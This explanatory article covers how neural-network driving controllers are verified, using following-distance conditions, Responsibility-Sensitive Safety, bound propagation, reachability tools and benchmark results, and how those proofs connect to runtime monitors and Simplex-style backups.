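# Verifying neural-network safety controllers for autonomous vehicles and connecting the results to runtime monitors

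## Learned controllers, safety claims and runtime monitors

Many times a second, an autonomous vehicle's sensors measure its surroundings, software estimates where the vehicle is and what is near it, and a controller chooses how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. The vehicle moves, and the cycle repeats. In a growing number of vehicles, a neural network makes some or all of the controller's choices. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which engineers set by training on recorded or simulated driving instead of writing out rules. A network that maps measurements or estimated states to driving commands is called a learned controller. People can tell almost nothing from its parameters about what it will do in situations that the training left out, so confidence in it has to rest on other evidence.

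Evidence that a learned controller is safe can come from verification, which engineers carry out before the vehicle drives, and from runtime monitors, which are programs that check a stated condition while the vehicle drives and raise an alarm when it fails. Monitors complement verification because every verification result holds only under certain conditions, some of which a monitor can check on the road.

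The idea of steering with a neural network predates modern deep learning. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace it from ALVINN, an early system that turned road images into steering commands, through PilotNet, a network that learned from human drivers and controlled a car on real roads, to current planners. Many of these planners output a trajectory (a path with timing) for a lower-level controller to follow. They say that most public work on such systems reports better benchmark results, and that formal verification of large driving networks is far less developed.

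A much smaller case shows the reasoning. Two cars travel in the same direction in one lane, and the rear car is autonomous. Its network receives both cars' speeds and the gap between them, and outputs an acceleration or braking command. The driver in front may brake at any moment, and the rear car must not hit the lead car. This case has no bends, pedestrians or overtaking, but it keeps most of the difficulty because the right command now depends on what both cars do over the next several seconds, sensors can mismeasure the gap, and a wet road lengthens stopping distances.

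### Three roles for a network

In the example, the network is the main controller, in charge during ordinary driving. Robotaxis use networks this way too. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large "teacher" models that learn to generate driving actions and are used to train smaller "student" models, which run in the car and produce its trajectories.

A network can also serve as the backup controller, which takes over once a monitor flags the main one as unsafe. Engineers usually prefer a simpler backup, such as a fixed routine that brakes to a halt, but a crude backup can keep the vehicle safe in fewer situations, so it has to step in earlier. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tries to cover more situations by combining a neural backup with several hand-designed ones. The network acts in the states between the designed backups' safe regions,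 and control passes smoothly to a designed backup as the system approaches that backup's region. The combination produces a larger invariant, meaning a set of states that the system never leaves once inside.

Finally, a network can filter another controller's commands. A filter is one kind of safety controller, a component with authority to override or limit driving commands to keep the vehicle safe. Researchers also use the term "shield" for a runtime component that restricts a controller to actions known to be safe or replaces unsafe ones. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, which assigns each state a number that is non-negative in the safe region. The filter forbids commands that would make this number fall too fast. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, observe that engineers commonly add such a filter to a finished network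 with fixed, hand-tuned settings, which often makes the result overcautious. They instead train the controller together with a network that chooses the settings. Their method assumes a valid barrier function is already available, and they evaluated it in simulation.

Assurance is weaker when the safety function is itself a neural network. A barrier certificate is a function of the state whose behaviour along trajectories proves that the system stays safe, or bounds the probability that it does, and researchers now train networks to serve as such functions. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that a shield built on a learned certificate carries no guarantee of correctness until someone verifies the certificate. Learned checkers in commercial use raise a similar question. Waymo (2026) describes a separate "AI-based" safety system in its cars that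 monitors every trajectory the driving model proposes. A second network helps if it errs in different places from the first, but building it separately is not enough to show that it does.

The consequences of a network's mistakes depend on its role. A main controller can make frequent mistakes without causing a crash if a reliable filter checks its output, while a mistake by the filter may reach the brakes uncorrected. This makes it attractive to verify the filter alone. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that the safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) "should attach to the gate, not to the generator". Engineers could then retrain the driving network without repeating the argument. The same draft warns that a widely used way of certifying such gates violates the conditions this approach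 requires.

### Why the control loop matters

The rear car can still crash even if its network is proven to brake, for every possible input, whenever the gap is below twenty metres. At motorway speed, braking at twenty metres may be too late, or the network may brake, release the brakes a second later and then brake again. Researchers call this kind of property open-loop because it concerns a single execution of the network. Whether the cars collide depends on many successive executions and on how both cars move between them.

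The clearest demonstration comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype compressed its very large table of turn advisories into 45 small neural networks. These became a popular benchmark for verification tools, and most of that work checked open-loop rules, such as that the system commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together. They made the problem easier for the system by assuming perfect sensors, advisories followed at once, and an intruder that only flies straight. They worked backwards from near-collision states in one-second steps, looking for a permitted starting state that led there, and usually found one in less than a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft was already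 moving clear of the intruder's track when the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

Developers often score a road-driving planner by comparing its output with what a human driver did in a recorded scene. As Guan and colleagues explain, this method tests the planner only in situations that the human driver got into. When the planner drives, its small deviations lead it into situations that the recording doesn't contain, and other road users respond to what it does. A planner that scores well on recordings can therefore still drift off the road or collide with something.

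For these reasons the central task is closed-loop verification, which checks the controller together with a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. Even this leaves out part of the real loop if the model gives the controller the true gap. In a car, perception software has to estimate the gap, often with its own neural networks, and if the estimate is ten metres too long, even a flawless braking rule will brake too late. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes perception as more complicated and more error-prone than control.

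### Proof, statistics and monitoring

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds in all cases of a model. For a learned controller, a common method is to compute the reachable set, which contains all states the modelled system can enter from given starting states within a given time. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the task as proving that no unsafe state is reachable up to a fixed time horizon. A proof over ten seconds does not cover anything that happens later. An invariant, which is a set of states the system never leaves once inside, has no such time limit, but a suitable one may be hard to find.

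A proof doesn't cover anything its model leaves out, and these omissions can be easy to miss. Bak and Tran proved safety for part of the aircraft system's operating range, but for a modified system that rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before running the networks. Their proof also checked for collisions only once a second. They state that safety of the rounded system does not imply safety of the original.

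Statistical verification bounds the probability of failure without checking every case. Engineers draw many runs at random from a stated distribution of situations, count the failures and compute an upper bound on that probability at a stated confidence. "At most one crash in 10,000 encounters, at 95% confidence" means that the procedure used would give a false bound in no more than 5% of repetitions of the whole experiment. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes this from searching for failures. A search that finds none may have been a poor search, and it does not by itself give a probability of failure.

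The bound does not rule out rare failures, and it applies only to situations distributed like the sampled ones. In the aircraft study, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for encounters in which the two aircraft begin at different altitudes. The batches averaged 0.07 collisions each, or roughly one in 21 million simulations. In those collisions, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. A very low estimate of the failure probability would have been correct here, even though the system still steered into collisions from particular starting points.

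Real driving produces statistics too, but slowly. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that automated cars would have to cover 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, a lower fatality rate than human drivers, who have about one fatality per 100 million miles. The estimate assumes no deaths over that distance, which a fleet with the human fatality rate would have only about a one in twenty chance of achieving. When they wrote, Waymo had claimed 20 million miles. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) puts the company's driverless total above 200 million, so the required distance now looks attainable. Jackson and colleagues also object that every change to the software undermines the statistics gathered before it, and this objection still stands.

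A runtime monitor checks only the run in progress. It doesn't have to predict which situations will arise, but it establishes nothing about other runs, and it can use only what the sensors and software expose. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, note that some verified properties depend on hidden physical states or on the future, so no monitor can check them directly. For example, the rear car can measure the gap but not how hard the driver in front is going to brake, and it may learn how slippery the road is only by braking. The monitor also has to watch a condition that fails while there is still room to act, because an alarm at the moment of contact is too late. If the monitor is too sensitive, however, the car will brake for harmless things such as snowflakes.

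When a monitor raises an alarm, something must act on it. This is usually done with the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor checks the vehicle's state and switching logic decides whether the main controller or a backup has authority. The designers work out the states from which the backup can still keep the vehicle safe, and the logic switches before the vehicle leaves them. This arrangement is called runtime assurance. Jackson and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 777, in which a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits. Much of the published testing with neural networks is on small machines. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested it on a laboratory pendulum and a small rover, and the cases of Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural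 Simplex Architecture*, include a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. These trials support the general scheme but provide little evidence about a car at motorway speed.

### The four parts of a claim

"The controller is safe" is too vague to prove or measure. Zheng and colleagues note that even "maintain a safe distance" has a precise meaning only once someone specifies the context, the uncertainty and the assumptions about the environment. A checkable claim has four parts, which for the two cars might be as follows.

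- The property is what must hold: the rear car never touches the lead car. This does not require the rear car to get anywhere. A car that refuses to move off satisfies it perfectly, and *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats the ability to complete a journey as a separate thing to check.
- The model describes how the system behaves: how quickly a braking command slows the car, how often the network runs, and how the lead car can move.
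- The assumptions are conditions on the vehicle, sensors or traffic without which the result does not apply. The lead car brakes no harder than a stated limit, the measured gap is correct to within a stated error, the tyres have a stated grip, and nobody cuts in.
- The certainty or confidence depends on the method. A proof covers every case of the model. A statistical result needs a probability bound, a confidence level and the distribution behind the samples.

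Many specifications already have this form, which Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call the assumption/guarantee style: the system assumes that some properties hold and guarantees others in turn. Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. Bak and Tran proved their rounded aircraft system safe provided that its own aircraft flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, a proof that took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. When they changed the range to 950 to 1,000, they found a collision in the original system. It would therefore be wrong to report the first result as "verified safe" without giving the speed range.

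For a road vehicle, some of the assumptions come from its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which its maker intends it to drive itself. Others concern the machinery, such as the error of a distance sensor. Either kind can fail when the car is not close to crashing. If the distance sensor starts to drift, the proof about the two cars stops applying at once, even though the gap between them may still be large. A monitor that watches the sensor can then switch to the backup before the gap closes. The backup also depends on assumptions, and on ice the emergency braking may fail at the same time as the main controller's proof stops applying.

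Engineers working on such a vehicle therefore begin by writing down the claim, including the model and its assumptions. They then try to prove it, which is harder when the controller reads camera or laser data directly. If they cannot prove it, they bound the probability of failure. They build the runtime system around the verified part and derive its monitors from the proof's assumptions. They complete the safety case last because it uses all of these results to support a claim about the whole vehicle.

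## Stating the property, the vehicle model and the assumptions

Whether the rear car will ever touch the lead car depends on what both cars do next, so software cannot check this at a single moment. Engineers therefore look for a condition on only the current distance and the two cars' current speeds that rules out a later collision. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses such a condition in a highway study. The condition follows from school mechanics.

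### The following-distance condition

The model treats each car as a point on a line, say its midpoint. If both cars have length L, they touch when the points are L apart. The follower drives at speed v and the leader at speed w, and neither reverses.

In the worst case the leader brakes as hard as it can, at a deceleration B, until it stops. It needs w/B seconds for this and averages half its initial speed, so it covers w²/(2B). The follower brakes too, but it can count only on a deceleration b, the braking it can guarantee, and it covers v²/(2b). Cars that start a distance d apart therefore come to rest d + w²/(2B) − v²/(2b) apart. This must exceed L, which gives the condition:

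d > L + v²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

If both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with b = 5 m/s², B = 8 m/s² and L = 5 m, the follower needs 62.5 m to stop and the leader 39.1 m. Their midpoints must therefore be more than 28.4 m apart, so the gap between the bumpers must exceed 23.4 m. Braking only when that gap falls below 20 m would be too late.

The derivation compares only the resting positions, which works only if b is no larger than B. Under that condition, once the follower is the faster car it stays faster until it stops, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. A separate check that d is at least L covers the start. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, calls the ordering of the two braking rates crucial to the proof. Suppose the follower drives at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the leader drives at 20 m/s and brakes at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a minimum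 distance of 11.25 m, but the follower gains 12.5 m on the leader before their speeds match. Cars that start 12 m apart therefore satisfy the formula and collide while both are still moving.

### The distance that a command uses up

A controller issues a command, and that command stays in force until the next one. Let T be the longest time between commands. If the follower accelerates at a (negative for braking) and the leader brakes hard just afterwards, the follower first travels vT + aT²/2 and then has to stop from the new speed v + aT. The total is:

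vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

Multiplying out the square and collecting terms turns this into v²/(2b), the stopping distance from before, plus an extra

(a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + vT)

The second bracket is the distance the car travels during the period. The first bracket multiplies that distance by zero when the car brakes at b, by one when it coasts, and by more than one when it accelerates, because the car must later brake to lose the speed it gains.

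With T = 0.1 s, coasting adds 2.5 m and raises the required distance to 30.9 m. Accelerating at 2 m/s² adds 3.5 m and raises it to 32.0 m. At a distance of 31.5 m, the follower may therefore coast but not accelerate. If a command calls for braking harder than b, the calculation still uses b, because harder braking is not guaranteed. If a command would stop the follower before the period ends, the calculation uses the stopping distance for that command, because the formula would otherwise have the follower rolling backwards.

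The required distance is very sensitive to b, the follower's guaranteed braking. If a slippery road cuts b to 3 m/s², the follower's stopping distance grows from 62.5 m to 104.2 m, and the required distance grows from 28.4 m to about 70 m, even for a car that is already braking. A follower 32 m behind, which is far enough on a dry road, would hit the leader at about 15 m/s on the slippery road if the leader braked at 8 m/s².

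That calculation keeps the leader's braking, B, at 8 m/s². If the road were slippery for both cars, B would fall too, and a drop in the same proportion, to 4.8 m/s², would reduce the required distance to about 44 m. But the follower can't measure the leader's tyre grip, and the ice may lie only under the follower. Keeping B at 8 m/s² is therefore safer, though it requires a much longer following distance.

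### Why this covers a trip of any length

A car's stopping point is where it would come to rest, assuming that the follower brakes at b and the leader at B. The condition is that the leader's stopping point lies more than L beyond the follower's.

The leader's stopping point stays fixed while it brakes at B and moves forward if it brakes less hard, coasts or accelerates. The follower's stopping point likewise stays fixed while it brakes at b, and any weaker braking, coasting or acceleration moves it forward by exactly the extra distance derived above. The controller permits such a command only if there is room for that movement, and otherwise it brakes. The condition therefore holds again at the end of the period, and full braking is still available. The same argument applies to every later period, so the states that satisfy the condition form an invariant.

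Prebet and colleagues checked the argument with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The property must also hold between decisions, so their invariant uses the time left in the current period instead of the full T. The controller can run at irregular intervals, as long as none exceeds T.

The theorem excludes starting states in which a crash is already unavoidable. A third car cutting in can create such a state, because the follower's controller did not set the distance to the new leader.

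### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and IEEE 2846

The best-known published rule of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), proposed by researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing to stop its neighbours from driving into it, and that a rule that kept it out of such positions would prevent it from driving at all. They therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash, and they borrow the standard from the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their acts could harm others.

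RSS formalises five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. Its safe distance for a single lane has the same algebraic form as the condition above, except that it is measured from bumper to bumper, so L drops out, and a response time replaces T. The main difference is that RSS assumes the follower accelerates at the maximum allowed rate throughout the response time, whatever it is actually doing. With a response time of 0.1 s and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², both rules give 32.0 m between midpoints, or 27.0 m of clear road. For a follower already braking at b, the highway condition requires 3.5 m less.

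When the distance stops being safe, RSS requires a "proper response": the car must start braking at a minimum rate within the response time and continue until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. Hasuo interprets that rate as the hardest comfortable braking and gives example values of 4 m/s² for this rate, 8 m/s² for the leader's braking, 2 m/s² for acceleration and 0.3 s for the response time. At 25 m/s, these values require about 50 m of clear road instead of 27 m. About two thirds of the increase comes from the weaker braking and the rest from the slower response.

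Hasuo also observed that the RSS proofs were done by hand, which leaves room for error, and suggested using theorem provers such as KeYmaera X. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a KeYmaera X proof that the lengthwise rule prevents collisions and is optimal. However, each RSS rule covers only one driving scenario, and Hasuo expects the number of scenarios to be huge.

Any rule of this kind depends on what other road users may do. Hasuo excludes the case of a comet stopping the lead car dead, and few would object, but other exclusions are harder to settle. The engineering standards body IEEE (2022) addresses them in standard 2846, which sets out the minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers must consider in safety-related models. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of whether a human driver would expect a pedestrian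 near the road to jump sideways into it at any moment. The limit B is also an assumption about reasonably foreseeable behaviour.

The standard is narrower than a safety rule. It does not cover perception or prediction errors, and its scope statement disclaims any guarantee that the overall system is safe in all scenarios. A companion document, IEEE (2024), recommends ways to find values for the assumptions, update them as a scene unfolds and validate the chosen values.

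### Are worst-case rules too cautious?

A car that always prepares for the worst may repeatedly leave gaps, then fall back when other drivers fill them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses human drivers and blocks traffic. If the follower assumed no limit on the leader's braking, it would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and the required distance in the running example would rise from 28.4 m to 67.5 m.

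They reply that regulation should set B at a reasonable value, with different parameters for human and robotic drivers and for wet, icy or snowy roads. On dry roads this largely answers the objection, because a 27 m gap at 25 m/s is only about one second of travel. However, the guarantee then depends on how hard the leader brakes. If the follower keeps a 28.4 m gap on the assumption that the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s², and the leader brakes at 10 m/s², the follower hits it at about 9 m/s even if it starts braking at the same instant.

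The objection is stronger when conditions vary. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), which examines RSS on real vehicles, finds it hard to ensure safety across widely varying conditions while leaving the car enough freedom to drive. A single value of b that is safe on ice would make the car keep the same long distance on dry roads. The paper instead uses "micro" operational design domains, small sets of conditions that can each have their own parameters. The risk is then selecting the wrong domain, for instance by using the dry-road value on a road that has begun to freeze.

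Hasuo mentions letting the car swerve as well as brake as another way to make the rules less strict. This shortens the required distance, but the proof then has to cover whatever is in the next lane.

### A register of assumptions

Every number in the condition depends on an assumption, and the model behind it adds several more. A useful register states each assumption in a form that could turn out to be false, such as "the leader brakes no harder than 8 m/s²". In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) excluded statements like "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" from their survey of assumptions because nothing could count as a violation.

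The register below is for the two cars at 25 m/s. The distances are between the cars' midpoints. They assume the follower is already braking, except in the reaction-time row.

| Assumption | Effect if it is wrong | Can the car observe it while driving? |
|---|---|---|
| Braking: the follower's brakes, tyres and load allow at least b | At 3 m/s² instead of 5, the required distance rises from 28.4 m to about 70 m | Partly. It can detect some brake faults early, but it measures its deceleration only when it brakes |
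| Road surface: there is enough grip for b | Same as for braking | Partly. Rain, temperature and wheel slip are clues |
| Reaction time: a new command takes effect within T | Each further 0.1 s of coasting adds 2.5 m | Yes, by timing the software and the brakes' response |
| Sensor error: the gap and both speeds are correct | Reading the leader's speed 1 m/s too high hides a need for 3.1 m more | Partly. It can compare sensors, but it never has the true value |
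| Leader's braking: no harder than B | At 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required distance rises to 36.3 m | Only once the leader is braking |
| Leader's direction: it never reverses | The leader's stopping point moves towards the follower | Yes, as it happens |
| Other traffic: nobody cuts in | The new distance may already be too short | Yes, as it happens |
| Vehicle length: both cars are L long | Behind a 15 m lorry, contact occurs at 10 m between midpoints, not 5 m | Roughly, from its sensors |

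The assumptions about braking and road surface can change the result most, but the car can only partly check them before it needs to brake. Reaction time is much easier to check, but a small overrun adds only a few metres to the stopping distance. A runtime monitor could check any assumption that the car can observe. For the others, the developer can choose a more cautious value or exclude the doubtful conditions from the operational design domain, for example by keeping the car off the road in frost.

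Developers can also move an assumption into the condition. Suppose the sensors may misjudge the gap by up to 1 m and each speed by up to 0.5 m/s. If the follower allows for the worst combination, its required distance while braking rises from 28.4 m to 33.5 m. The proof then holds for errors up to those limits, and the register needs to list the limits instead of perfect sensors.

### What published guarantees assume

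Sensor error is easy to leave out of a model. The highway model bounds braking, acceleration, speed and reaction time, but it has no term for an error in the measured gap. The survey by Li and colleagues suggests that this omission is common. It covers 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, machines in which software controls a physical process. Of these, 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand and labelled each assumption by subject.

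Assumptions about the mathematical model made up 53.8% of the labels. External constraints such as traffic and faults accounted for 19.0%, physical matters such as actuators, timing and starting states for 18.7%, and sensing and perception together for only 8.5%. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, at 27%, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety than of those supporting feasibility or performance. Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so.

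Assumptions specific to neural networks were also rare, even though learned components are common in these systems. Papers usually treated the network as another smooth function in the model. When a guarantee based on such a model fails, it can be hard to tell whether the network was responsible. Many safety guarantees, like the following-distance theorem, also held only from particular starting states.

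These percentages describe what researchers write down, which may differ from what they know or what companies do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that page limits may explain some omissions and that their broadest label may include assumptions about sensors and networks. They also acknowledge that their search terms probably favoured modelling and verification over perception. The survey covers robots and other machines as well as cars, so its percentages are not estimates for road vehicles.

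Their recommendations still apply to the two cars. A paper should state the set of starting states, the limits on sensor noise, dropouts and delay, and the properties required of the network. If a guarantee is probabilistic, the paper should also state which quantities are random and what level of risk is acceptable. Li and colleagues also ask for a short sensitivity analysis, which for the following-distance condition would show how much the condition depends on b.

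## Proving that a learned controller keeps the vehicle safe

Engineers can use the following-distance condition to work out which commands are safe in each state. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a network will output only those commands, so engineers still have to prove that it does. The methods below suit networks that read a few state variables, such as the gap and the two speeds. Networks that read camera or laser data have far more inputs and need extra techniques.

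All of these proofs depend on knowing what the network can output for any input in a given range. With that information, a tool can compute how the two cars may move over time, or show that they never leave a safe set of states.

### Bounding the network's output

Many networks consist of neurons called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s and the follower's network reads only the gap g between the bumpers, in metres. It has two ReLUs and outputs an acceleration a:

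n₁ = ReLU(g − 12)

n₂ = ReLU(g − 16)

a = −7.2 + 0.5n₁ − 0.5n₂

At this speed the gap has to exceed 23.4 m, so at any gap between 10 and 20 m the follower should brake at 5 m/s² or harder. The property to prove is that the acceleration a is at most −5 m/s² for every gap g from 10 to 20 m.

Bound propagation pushes the input range through the network one layer at a time. Since g − 12 lies between −2 and 8, n₁ lies between 0 and 8, and n₂ likewise lies between 0 and 4. The weakest braking that these ranges allow is −7.2 + 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 0 = −3.2, which is not enough for a proof. But n₁ = 8 and n₂ = 0 can never occur together, because n₁ reaches 8 only at a gap of 20 m and n₂ is zero only up to 16 m. The calculation allows this combination because it treats the two ranges as independent, even though both neurons depend on the same gap.

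Better tools keep this connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines in g. Between 10 and 20 m, n₁ is at most 0.8(g − 10), the line that joins its values at the two ends, and n₂ is at least λ(g − 16) for any slope λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, these lines give a ≤ −3.2 − 0.1g, which is at most −4.2. With λ = 0.8, the terms in g cancel and the bound improves to −4.8. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes how current tools tune such slopes automatically with the gradient methods used to train networks.

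The bound still misses −5 by 0.2, so the tool splits the problem, a procedure called branch and bound. It can split at 16 m, where n₂ becomes active. Below 16 m, n₂ is zero and n₁ is at most 4, so a is at most −5.2. Above 16 m, both neurons are active and a = −7.2 + 0.5(g − 12) − 0.5(g − 16), which simplifies to −5.2. Both pieces satisfy the property, which completes the proof.

Only neurons that can be either on or off within the region need splitting, but 30 such neurons have more than a billion combinations. Branch and bound is practical because a single tight bound can settle many combinations at once, and because graphics processors can bound many pieces in parallel. When a network has only a few inputs, splitting the input range often works better than splitting neurons.

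The annual VNN-COMP competition compares tools for this task on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN first, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. α,β-CROWN uses the method of the worked example at a much larger scale, and can also call an exact integer-programming solver for smaller networks. The competition tests tools on networks in isolation, so a high rank is weak evidence of how well a tool would handle a moving car, but several closed-loop tools use the same bounding software as a component.

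### Following the loop forward in time

To cover a whole manoeuvre, a tool computes the reachable set step by step. It starts from a set of states, such as a range of gaps and speeds, and bounds the commands that the network can output for any state in that set. It then uses the vehicle model to compute the states that can result over one control period and encloses them in a simple shape, such as a box. If the box contains no unsafe state, the tool repeats the procedure from that box. Each box usually includes some states that the model can't reach, but it contains every state that the model can reach, so a run in which no box contains an unsafe state proves safety for the steps computed.

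The set of surplus states can grow quickly. Suppose the controller halves any error in the gap at each step, so that an error of up to 1 m shrinks to 0.5 m, then to 0.25 m. A naive tool bounds the error and the correction separately, at −1 to 1 m and −0.5 to 0.5 m. Adding the two ranges gives −1.5 to 1.5 m, because the tool doesn't track that the correction always opposes the error. After ten steps the true error is below 1 mm, but the computed range is about 58 m either way. A range that wide includes collisions, so the proof fails even though the system is safe.

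Expressing each later state in terms of the starting state fixes this problem, because an error e then becomes e − 0.5e = 0.5e and the range shrinks as it should. This takes more computing time, so Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, tries plain boxes first and switches to the more careful calculation at the steps where the boxes fail.

The shape used to enclose the vehicle's possible states also affects how much the computed set grows. When a vehicle turns, its possible positions and headings often form a long, tilted set, and an upright box around that set has empty corners. The next step treats these corners as real states and adds new ones. The tool CORA reduces this growth by using shapes that can tilt and curve. CLIPPER uses boxes but can split the set partway through the manoeuvre as well as at the start. With an equal number of pieces, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times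 smaller on two benchmarks but took somewhat more time.

A controller that acts more often can be harder to verify, because error builds up at every step. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) discusses this problem for a taxiing aircraft. Earlier proofs for that system assumed one command per second, and raising the rate shrank the area that existing methods could prove safe. Controllers that act more often usually drive better, so slowing one down to obtain a proof may make the vehicle worse. The paper instead models a controller that acts continuously, using a simple linear approximation of the network in each small region plus an allowance for the approximation's error.

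A reachability proof normally covers a fixed length of time, but it holds indefinitely if the reachable set stops growing. If every state reachable after a step already lies in the set from the step before, all later states lie there too. This may happen with cruise control if the lead car's behaviour is simple enough, but it usually won't on a journey through changing traffic.

Some tools cover the vehicle's continuous motion between time steps, while others, including CLIPPER, model only its state at each step. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 1 m between checks 0.1 s apart, so a proof that covers only the steps needs an extra margin to apply to the real motion.

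### Results on the vehicle benchmarks

The ARCH-COMP competition has a category for closed loops that contain neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, which applied four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) to the same 12 benchmarks as in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). The organisers don't rank the tools, because each suits different problems. The tools also don't all analyse the same system, because immrax treats the network as acting continuously even where the benchmark specifies a command every 0.1 s.

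One benchmark closely resembles the two-car case. The follower's controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the follower's speed, and the distance and relative speed between the cars. The follower starts 79 to 100 m behind the leader at about 30 m/s, and the leader travels at about 32 m/s. The leader then receives a command to brake at 2 m/s². For the next 5 s, the follower must stay behind the leader by at least 10 m plus the distance it would travel in 1.4 s at its current speed, which comes to about 52 m at the start.

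The unicycle benchmark models a simplified car that steers. It has four state variables (two for position, one each for heading and speed), and its controller is a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The car has to reach a small target region within 10 s.

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 problem instances from nine of the 2025 systems. They converted the motion to discrete steps and adapted CROWN-Reach and immrax to match, so the times they report are not competition results. The table shows the time to a proof, in seconds, for the instances closest to driving.

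| Instance | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 111.0 | No proof |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 13.3 | No proof | 3,941 | 16,348 | No proof |
| Navigation 1 | 865.1 | 265.1 | No proof | Unsupported | Unsupported | No proof |
| Navigation 2 | 105.5 | 7.4 | No proof | Unsupported | Unsupported | No proof |

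CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 instances, CORA eight and immrax seven. CLIPPER proved the specification in six instances and computed reachable sets for four others, whose specifications turned out not to hold. Its lead is clearest on the straight-line cruise-control problem. CORA was faster on all three steering problems in the table. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to its shapes following the turning motion better than boxes do. No tool solved the quadrotor problem, which has 12 state variables, or the spacecraft docking problem, which has only four.

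The cruise-control proof shows that this network copes with a gentle slowdown from a narrow set of states, but not that it could handle an emergency stop. The lead car's 2 m/s² braking command is a quarter of the braking that the running example allows for, and the car is still moving at about 23 m/s when the 5 s end. The starting speeds vary by only 0.2 m/s. To cover an emergency stop, an engineer would have to repeat the calculation with harder braking, many more starting states and enough time for both cars to stop.

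### Sets that the vehicle never leaves

An invariant removes the time limit. To prove safety with one, an engineer proposes a set of states and shows three things:

- Every permitted starting state lies in the set.
- No unsafe state lies in the set.
- From any state in the set, one more step of the closed loop leads back into it.

The system can therefore never reach an unsafe state, however long it runs. The last condition is usually the hardest to check because it involves the network and the vehicle's motion together. Network verifiers often can't express the motion, and general-purpose logic solvers handle large networks poorly.

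In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2023) divide the work between a network verifier and a logic solver. For a given region, the verifier finds a range that contains every command the network could issue. The solver then checks whether any command in that range could take the system out of the proposed set. If none could, the region needs no more checking. If all of them would, the proposed set is not an invariant. Otherwise, the method splits the region into smaller pieces and checks each one.

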